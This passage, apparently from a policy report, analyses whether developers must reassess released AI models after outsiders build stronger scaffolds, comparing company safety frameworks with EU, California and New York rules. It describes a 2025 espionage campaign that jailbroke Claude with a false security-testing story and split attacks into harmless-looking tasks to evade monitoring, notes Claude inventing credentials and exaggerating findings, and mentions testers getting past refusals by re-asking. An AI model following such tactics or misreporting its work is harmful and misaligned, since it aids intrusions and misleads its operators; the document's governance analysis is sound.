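| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Stop deploying to new customers and check existing deployments for emergencies | Once the ability is "apparent" |
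| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Carry out a full assessment, and apply ASL-3 safeguards if it cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Due in month 6, ideally finished by about month 7 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Cover the model in the next Risk Report and discuss whether it has crossed the threshold | Between month 4 and month 11 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Start work on safeguards if the model appears likely to cross the threshold, and reassess its tests "as needed" | No date |
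| Google DeepMind | Assess how close the model is to the threshold and plan a response, if it accepts that the model has reached its alert threshold | No date for a model that stays the same |
| Microsoft | Repeat its tests | Month 6 |
| Meta, Amazon, xAI | Nothing on a regular schedule | No date |

The range for version 3.4 is wide because it depends on when reports are published relative to the scaffold's appearance. If Anthropic published its last report in month 0, the next is due by month 6 and has to cover the model as it stood no more than 30 days before publication, so it should account for the scaffold. But if the company chose a cutoff date just before the scaffold appeared and published its report 30 days later, in month 5, that report could leave the scaffold out, and the next would not be due until month 11. Anthropic may include more recent information in a report, but it does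 not promise that this information will be complete.

Google DeepMind might accept the outsider's figure as an alert, because it can consider information other than its own test scores when it sets an alert threshold. It might instead wait for its own testers to reproduce the figure, and its framework sets no deadline for that.

Anthropic's three policies have become weaker over time, judged only by how quickly they require a developer to act on this result. The first required action as soon as the ability was apparent, the second allowed about three months, and the third allows up to seven months. This comparison is a little unfair to version 3.4, which at least requires Anthropic to explain its conclusion publicly. Anthropic can also act sooner than required, and it probably would with a result like this one.

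A deadline of about a month seems feasible. Anthropic aimed to finish full assessments in that time under version 2.2, and version 3.4 gives it 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical 25 days after suspecting it, and built a new test in that time. None of the seven companies has applied such a deadline to a released model that an outsider has improved.

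The developer would have good reason to check the result before acting on it. If the suite has 100 tasks, a score of 62 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the model's true success rate could easily be a little under 60 percent. The outsider might also have tuned the scaffold on the same tasks, as Palisade did with its hacking agent, or counted the best of many attempts. Reproducing the result on new tasks would resolve much of this uncertainty.

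If doubt remained after that, the burden of proof would decide the outcome. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could hardly have shown that a model with this score was far enough below the threshold, so it would have treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI's advisory group would ask whether the model had crossed the threshold, and could reasonably conclude that it did not yet know and order a deeper investigation.

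The result would also be different if OpenAI had built the scaffold itself and added it to ChatGPT as a major new feature in month 4. This would be a significant change to an existing deployment, so OpenAI would have to assess it before launch and, if the model had reached High, put the matching safeguards in place by then. OpenAI would therefore have a deadline for its decision, which it doesn't have when someone else releases the same software, even though users gain the same ability either way.

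## When the law requires a new assessment

In the European Union, a company may have a legal duty to reassess a released model when a scaffold built by someone else makes it more capable. In California, and in New York from January 2027, developers must report on a model only when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" one, and they largely decide what counts as substantial.

### The EU Code of Practice

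The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, which could contribute to large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out detailed steps for meeting those duties. The European Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting.

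The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must meet them another way, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

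The safety rules cover few companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

### New tools, more compute and new integrations

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to assess its risks and explain in a Model Report why they are acceptable. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. They must elicit at least as much capability as the people likely to misuse the model could.

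Signatories must also test the model in the kind of software that people will probably use with it. This includes software already used with similar models, if the signatory knows about it and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. So if someone publishes a strong hacking scaffold for one company's model, another company may have to use an equivalent scaffold in its next full assessment.

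Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The Code doesn't set the size of this margin, but the company must give details of it in the Model Report. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company in the earlier example, whose model scored 35 percent against a threshold of 60, could write that its case fails if any public scaffold takes the model above 50 percent. The regulator would then have a precise reassessment trigger in writing. It would be much harder to hold a company to a vague condition such as "major advances in scaffolding".

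After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or in what it has access to, such as through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute"
- a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into other software
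- a development that suggests the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or that greatly improves evaluation methods

New tools, more inference compute and changes in how a model is integrated can each be a reason to update its assessment, even if the weights stay the same. A new elicitation technique can also be a reason before anyone has tried it on the model, because it may show that the original tests were too weak.

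The Code also covers improvements made by others. Samwald and colleagues define "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", and they treat versions with different tools as versions of the same model. The signatory remains responsible for updating even if someone else built the scaffold.

The word "materially" limits when an update is required. A scaffold that raises a model's score from 5 to 9 percent, when the threshold is 60 percent, would probably not require one. The signatory makes that judgement first, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could disagree.

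To make an update, the signatory has to repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. If the company changed the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. If an outsider built the scaffold, the company should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. The Code doesn't define that period, but it suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks. An update within two or three months would therefore be easier to defend than one that took a year.

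Signatories also have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities and access to tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. An older model that many customers still use may no longer be among the company's most capable, so its report may never be due for a scheduled update, but the company still has to respond to a material change in the model.

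### Finding out about a new scaffold

The time limit for an outsider's scaffold starts when the company becomes aware of it, so a company that doesn't look for such scaffolds could avoid the duty for a long time. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, supporting public leaderboards and talking to outside researchers. Signatories have to take these examples into account but don't have to use every one.

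A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. With the second version, refusals don't hide what a better scaffold adds. The signatory normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. It doesn't have to give this access for a model it considers about as safe as one it has already assessed.

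Monitoring ends when the company withdraws the model from the market. Like Anthropic's Risk Reports, it therefore doesn't cover a withdrawn model whose weights have been stolen.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to a spokesman's September statement quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

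As an exception, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so if someone built a much better scaffold for it now, the AI Office might be unable to insist on a new assessment until August 2027. Outsiders have had the most time to improve these older models, although newer ones are usually more dangerous.

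Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and gives the date as 1 September.

The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. It found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

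The monitoring questions are relevant because a company that doesn't know how people use its model is unlikely to notice a new scaffold. But the requests arose from incidents, so they don't establish how quickly a company must reassess a model that an outsider has improved without causing an incident.

Outsiders can at least report a provider they think has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for companies that build AI systems on another company's model to report infringements by its provider, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. A start-up whose agent was unexpectedly good at hacking could tell the model's provider first, and go to the AI Office if the provider did nothing.

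### California's SB 53

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

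The law does not define "substantially modified". Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Smaller developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they may have no stated definition.

Most of the wording in SB 53 suggests that adding a scaffold does not by itself modify the model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies", a phrase that seems to mean changes made through training. The law also defines deployment as making a model available for use, copying, modification or "combination with other software", so it treats combining a model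 with software as different from modifying it.

A broader reading has some support. The law defines an AI model as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy", and a scaffold can turn a chatbot into an agent that works alone for hours. Harm that a model causes together with other software also counts as a catastrophic risk if the model contributed materially. But this second point is about which harms a developer should consider, not when it has to reconsider them. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely, unless a developer adopts a broader one in its framework.

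A developer could easily write in its framework that adding a code terminal, or raising the token limit tenfold, makes a released model "substantially modified". It would then have to follow that rule, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. This requirement makes voluntary promises about retesting more valuable when a company includes them in its framework. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague, because a rival with a vaguer framework has less to comply with.

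The law is clearer when an outsider builds the scaffold. The developer that trained the model must publish a report when it deploys the model or a new version of it. The outsider has not trained a frontier model, and the developer has not deployed a new version, so neither has to report. SB 53 might not cover the model at all. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, stays outside the law no matter how capable a scaffold makes it.

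Other parts of the law could reveal the gain indirectly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If a developer's own staff adopted the outsider's scaffold, a summary might cover it. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that kept assuring the public that a model lacked an ability after reproducing a result that showed otherwise could have trouble defending that assurance, though it could avoid the problem by not commenting.

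The details depend partly on decisions California has yet to make. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but gives the state ways to check their claims. It lists several choices California still faces, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, which is probably the most important choice for scaffolds. If a framework can merely repeat that the company will report "substantial" modifications, outsiders can't predict whether a new set of tools will lead to a report. The paper also concludes that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment. Without it, the state would struggle to tell whether a company had dismissed a significant gain as a minor one.

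By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend changes. It could propose a definition of "frontier model" that depends less on training compute, but the law does not require it to define a substantial modification.

### New York's RAISE Act

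New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it close to California's. The amended law has the same gap as California's. It uses the phrase "substantially modified" in the same two places, the rules on transparency reports and on frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

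New York could close the gap more easily, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act. The department could, for instance, decide that a developer substantially modifies a model by adding tools that raise the model's score on a dangerous task by a stated amount. Extending the duty to outsiders' scaffolds would be harder, because the developer has to report when it deploys a model, and a rule can't easily treat somebody else's software as the developer's deployment.

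New York also gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The shorter deadline is unlikely to help with reassessment, because a new scaffold usually counts as an incident only after it has contributed to harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

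### The federal position

The main federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline requires a company to retest a released model, though the January standards could.

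The bills members of Congress proposed in 2026 mostly deal with shutting down models or penalizing violations. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Another bill, from Senators Schatz and Warner, would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Such a board might eventually require retesting, but press accounts of these bills do not describe a specific duty to reassess a model whose weights have not changed.

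Congress could also weaken the state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws. A House draft would pre-empt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

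### The same scaffold under each law

The table compares the EU and state rules for a released model.

| | What starts the duty | Who must act if an outsider builds the scaffold | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A material change, including in tools, compute or integrations, or six months for top models | The company that provides the model | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
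| California | The developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model | Nobody, unless the developer's own framework requires it | The public, with redactions |
| New York, from 2027 | The same as in California | Nobody, unless the developer's framework or a new state rule requires it | The public |

In the earlier example, an outsider publishes a scaffold in month 4 that raises a model's score to 62 percent, above the 60 percent threshold. A company following the EU Code would almost certainly have to reassess the model once it knew of the result. If the model was among its most capable, an update would probably be due in month 6 anyway. Under California law, the company could wait until it next deployed a new or substantially modified model, and the report it published then would not have to cover the old one.

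If the company added the same scaffold to its own product in month 4, the Code would require it to finish a full assessment before launch. SB 53 would require a report at launch only if the company's definition of a substantial modification covered the scaffold.

The EU's regulator would see much more of the evidence. Signatories have to give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, with only the redactions that national security laws require. They can get up to 15 more business days if they send an interim version. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

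In California, anyone can read a company's transparency report, but it contains only summaries of the assessments. The company can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require the company to send the full text to the state.

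## The case for and against counting outside improvements

Most company policies leave it to the developer to decide whether an outsider's scaffold calls for a new assessment. The argument that it should has two premises and a conclusion:

- Safeguards should match the harm that people can do with a model.
- Outsiders can increase that harm after release, by building better scaffolds or finding better elicitation methods.
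- So a model's capability level, which determines its safeguards, should follow what outsiders can do with it.

Companies already largely accept the first premise. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the Critical level means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". If tools count on the day of release, it is hard to see why tools that appear a month later should not. But harm also depends on conditions outside the model. For example, a scaffold might let an old model find browser flaws that defenders have already fixed using a newer one. The premise is therefore a reason to reassess the risk, which might not have grown.

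The second premise is well supported. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, and say some fine-tuning costs less than 0.01 percent as much as the original training. A person with $5,000 could therefore improve a model that only a few companies could afford to train. AI models can now also do some of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 percentage points from a scaffold it wrote for itself, and more from scaffolds that stronger models wrote. The best scaffold corrected 1,717 of the model's errors and introduced 105 new ones. Each new model may therefore help people improve the performance of older ones.

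The conclusion does not quite follow, because a higher level is useful only if it leads to better safeguards. A company might already have adequate safeguards, or it might add them without changing the level.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

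The group had built its own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split each operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The group told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

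Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security software, and the group's contribution was to connect them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with the users of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru, Moix and Klein attribute the higher score to how the group linked the techniques, and expect scaffolding to increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

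The campaign shows that outsiders can build a dangerous system around a released model. It is weaker evidence that the framework raised Claude's capabilities above the level Anthropic's tests had found, because Anthropic did not report how far Claude Code would have got without the framework. The operators' false story was a jailbreak and did not make Claude more capable. Claude also invented some credentials and exaggerated some discoveries, so the operators had to check its work.

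Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It could not have raised the model's level for cyberattacks, because its policy had no threshold for them. So a company can respond to an outside improvement without reclassifying the model. However, Anthropic responded only after the group had broken into several organisations, and no rule about capability levels required it to do more.

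### Unchanged weights and countless scaffolds

A developer can fairly object that its model has not changed and that somebody else built the dangerous part. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, answer with the example of a craftsman whose hands stay the same while his workshop improves. They assume that a model's weights set a ceiling on what any scaffold can achieve, but argue that a better scaffold may bring the model closer to that ceiling. An auditor who checks only the weights would miss this improvement. They did not test this hypothesis, but they propose an experiment that would hold a model fixed and add abilities to its scaffold one at a time.

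*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold while keeping the same model changed how agents approached problems on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research results. Agents in the Codex scaffold repaired the existing code directly 82 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in the CORE-Agent scaffold. On 26 problems where agents tried both repairing and rewriting the code, repairs worked 96 percent of the time and rewrites 68 percent. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a model can do without specifying the scaffold.

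Raising a model's capability level because of an outsider's scaffold does not imply that the developer is to blame, and it may not be. If the developer hosts the model, every request from the scaffold passes through the developer's servers, where usually only the developer can add safeguards.

No company can test every scaffold, but many scaffolds are variations on the same few ideas. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that a simple scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as an elaborate one. It also found that companies' own reported scores were usually 2 to 4 percent above the best open-source results, and attributed the gap to better scaffolds. A developer that tests with its best scaffold may therefore already be ahead of most of what outsiders publish.

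There is good reason to retest a model with several different scaffolds instead of only the one with the highest published score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds by different builders corrected partly different errors, and together they fixed 97 percent of the model's original mistakes. No single system would do that well, because a user would still have to know which scaffold to trust on each question.

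A more serious objection is that constant review takes a lot of resources, mainly staff time. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt at the practice network The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts with each of 20 scaffolds would cost about $17,000, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. But somebody has to adapt each scaffold to the test, read the transcripts and look for cheating, and the people who can do this also test new models. In August 2026, OpenAI would have been unwise to take its testers off Astra to try small variations on GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold. This is a convincing argument against a full assessment for every new scaffold, but a much weaker one against a quick check followed by a full assessment if the gain is large.

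### The 2023 exchange

People who worked on the first safety frameworks were already arguing about outside improvements in 2023. That October, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), posted as evhub. He wrote that developers could test capabilities "reliably and robustly" if they used fine-tuning and careful engineering.

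David Krueger strongly disagreed in a comment the next month. He argued that new elicitation techniques arrive often and unpredictably, and that a system with tools could be far more capable than the language model inside it. He thought a developer's privileged access to its model was unlikely to outweigh the ingenuity of the rest of the world.

Hubinger replied the following day that this was a very good point and his original statement was probably too strong. He agreed that developers should test with the best scaffolding they have, but thought the problem was "not that bad" for three reasons. In his view, gains from scaffolding were generally small, especially compared with gains from larger models. Developers could also test a model directly for abilities that would make scaffolds more effective, such as correcting its own errors. Finally, they could keep their largest models in-house,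 or give them only to a few partners whose scaffolds they could examine.

Early evidence contradicted his claim that gains were small. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best models in a minimal scaffold with the same models in the best scaffolds that outsiders had built. On a software engineering benchmark, the outside scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40 percent at their peak in late 2024. Historically, even the newest models failed to match the previous generation's best agent when they had only the minimal scaffold, so on that benchmark a good scaffold raised performance more than a new generation of model did.

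More recent results are closer to what Hubinger expected. The table uses the survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software. A gain of 4 points means more near the top of the scale than in the middle, so the last column gives the change in the odds of success.

| Change | Score before and after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weakest scaffold to strongest | 33.6% to 53.6% | 2.3 |
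| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, same scaffold | 49.0% to 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5, weakest scaffold to strongest | 73.2% to 77.6% | 1.3 |

Changing the older model's scaffold made almost as much difference as upgrading to a much newer model. The choice of scaffold mattered far less for the newer models, even after allowing for their higher scores. The comparison is rough because the last row mixes two models and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI also saw signs that the gap was closing by late 2025, but could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the latest models.

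Scaffolds still help some recent models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without a small addition to its prompt. The addition raised the model's average score in all four set-ups of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight maze comparisons, but made little consistent difference on command-line tasks. The better results also took more tokens, and the paper does not establish how much of the gain came from the extra computing.

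Hubinger did not discuss extra computing, which has turned out to matter a great deal. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. When the institute later experimented with larger token budgets, its best models could complete tasks seven times as long. At the February rate, new models would take about 13 months to bring the same improvement (log₂ 7 × 4.7). The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different methods, but it shows that gains without retraining can be large.

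An older model may still need reassessment, however large the next model's improvement is. The new model gets its own assessment, but the older one keeps its old safeguards unless somebody reconsiders them, so attackers may prefer it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, which involved illicit distillation, used the more capable Fable or Mythos models. These are selected cases that Anthropic caught, and the stronger models may have been available for only part of that time, but they are a good reason not to ignore a model because a better one exists.

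Hubinger's other two suggestions hold up better as advice than as predictions. He proposed that once models could correct their own errors well enough, a developer should allow only uses where it could examine the scaffold. Models now routinely read error messages and try again, yet companies sell access to many of them to customers who can build almost any scaffold. Anthropic has followed his advice more closely with its most capable models. Guru and colleagues describe how the company studies these models' hacking abilities before releasing them more widely, and requires defenders to go through a verification programme for some kinds of security work.

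### Buffers and rival models

If a company left a large enough safety buffer when it tested a model, it has already allowed for some outside improvement. Reclassifying the model every time a scaffold produced an expected gain would be wasteful. But the company still has to check what outsiders have achieved to know when a gain has exceeded its forecast.

The other argument for leaving an old model alone is that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, which is quite persuasive for models more than about six months old. UK AISI found that the best models with public weights were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released with public weights in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and cost about half as much per attempt on the practice network. If a new scaffold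 worked equally well with both, an attacker would have little reason to choose the model whose developer could monitor and ban them.

The argument that public models are already as capable is weak for the newest models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another model with weights due for public release, was significantly below the most recent leading models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only on short tasks, and on the practice network it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. These results also concern hacking and do not show that public models have caught up in biology. If every developer excused itself by pointing to the others, none of them would strengthen its safeguards. Rivals' models are also a reason to reconsider a model's safeguards, but not its capability level.

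### Counting some improvements but not others

One option between ignoring outside improvements and counting all of them is to count only widely accessible methods, as Anthropic did in version 2.2 of its policy. The company then doesn't have to guess about secret techniques. This works reasonably well where the main worry is an attacker with few resources, but badly against governments and organised criminals, who can build their own software. The espionage group's framework was private in 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that public frameworks reproduced much of the scaffolding. A company that waited for public versions would have counted this improvement only after the most capable attackers had used it.

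Counting what a named class of attacker could build avoids that delay. Testers would assume a team of engineers and a large computing budget for a state-sponsored group, and only software that anyone can download and run for a lone novice. This is probably the best basis for the assessment, because it links the test to a particular threat. But the classes are becoming harder to separate. Anthropic found that a hacktivist with stolen access keys and several individual criminals had each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If a novice can ask a strong model to write a scaffold for a weaker one, testers can no longer assume that novices use only ready-made software. They would have to revise their assumptions about each class as often as they revise their scaffolds.

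A narrower rule would count only gains on the bottleneck, the step that stops most attackers. Suppose an attack has three steps, which an attacker completes with probabilities of 90, 80 and 5 percent. The chance of completing all three is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036

or 3.6 percent. A scaffold that raises the second step from 80 to 95 percent increases this only to about 4.3 percent, but one that raises the third from 5 to 25 percent increases it to 18. A company with limited time should obviously test the third step first.

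A scaffold may help with the whole operation without making any single step much easier. The espionage group's advantage came from running many operations at once with little human labour. Testers who measured only the hardest technical step might have seen no improvement. A company could avoid this mistake by treating skilled labour as another possible bottleneck, but only if it thought to do so in advance. Once a scaffold removes one bottleneck, something else can become the limit.

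The most practical rule is probably to review released models on a schedule, and sooner if someone reports a large gain. "Large" could mean at least as big as the margin the company allowed for gains between tests, which was 15 points in the earlier example. The company would also need a deadline for checking the report. Google DeepMind made a less specific promise to update safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release made this necessary. Stelling and colleagues praised the promise but noted that it did not explain what would make an update necessary.

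Outsiders also need to know which rule applies. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), Anthropic announced its new schedule of Risk Reports without saying that it had dropped the requirement to reassess after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, writing months later, still described the old requirement as part of the current policy.

### How a developer could find out

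A rule about reported gains has no effect if nobody reports them. A developer that hosts its model can start by checking its own usage records. The individual tasks in the espionage campaign looked harmless, but the attack lasted long enough for usage monitoring to detect it. Anthropic has since begun to look for patterns such as long chains of autonomous actions, which may reveal a scaffold that no single request would.

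Monitoring is a limited measure of capability because it can't reveal abilities that nobody has used yet. Account records may also point to the wrong person. In one case Anthropic investigated, an attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim. Each developer also sees only how its own models are used, so it could miss a scaffold that attackers have so far used only with a competitor's models.

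Published research covers some of these gaps. A developer could rerun the most promising public scaffolds on its own tests for dangerous abilities, but the absence of an alarming paper is weak evidence of safety. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models, which found that the typical paper used models and methods already well behind the best available at the time of the research. The most capable attackers are also unlikely to publish.

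A developer could pay people to report improvements. Companies already offer bounties for jailbreaks, and a similar programme could reward a scaffold that raises a model's score on a private set of tasks by more than the developer expected. This would reach people who don't want to write papers. It would also pay them to make models more capable of dangerous things, so the tasks should be harmless stand-ins, and the winning scaffolds should stay private until the developer has checked them. Participants would need some vetting, because Anthropic reports that one attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies he had also broken into and extorted.

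Outside evaluators can look for dangerous gains directly, since they can test a model without its safeguards and handle sensitive results in confidence. They are especially useful if they retest older models. UK AISI often includes earlier models for comparison, but including a model for comparison doesn't mean trying to get the most out of it. In its study of models with public weights, the institute did not use model-specific elicitation and warned that it had probably slightly underestimated the models' capabilities.

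Incidents are the most convincing source of information, because when a model has helped someone break into a government agency, nobody can dismiss the result as a flaw in the benchmark. They are still the worst source to rely on, since the harm has already happened and investigators may still be unable to say whether the cause was a better scaffold, a jailbreak or a skilled operator.

A developer has none of these difficulties when it builds the scaffold itself. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, a new product made up of always-on agents that run on the existing model. Outsiders who build equally capable agents don't have to write such an appendix, so the developer has to find those agents itself.

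### Hosted models and public weights

The case for counting outside improvements is strongest for a hosted model, because the developer can act on a reassessment right away. The developer can see at least some of the new use, and if that use raises the model's capability level, it can add monitoring, restrict customers or block certain requests.

When a model's weights are public, outsiders can fine-tune it as well as build software around it, and they can run it on private machines. UK AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The model's own refusals may not be much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's cyber tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

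Reassessing a model after its weights are public can still give defenders a warning and the developer a reason not to release the weights of a similar model. Because reassessment cannot restore the safeguards, the developer has to allow for likely outside improvements before publishing the weights.

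## What can be done once a released model's level rises

A developer that hosts its model can respond to a higher capability level without changing the weights. It can monitor users more closely, block more requests, remove access to tools or fine-tuning, check who its customers are, answer some requests with a weaker model, or withdraw the model. Measures later in this list generally disrupt ordinary users more, but not all of them work better against a scaffold that someone else has built.

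### From closer monitoring to withdrawal

Closer monitoring disrupts ordinary users least, and it can catch an attack that a scaffold has split into harmless-looking requests, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily cut off a customer whose traffic looks suspicious enough. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the suspect user. Otherwise, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person running a scaffold.

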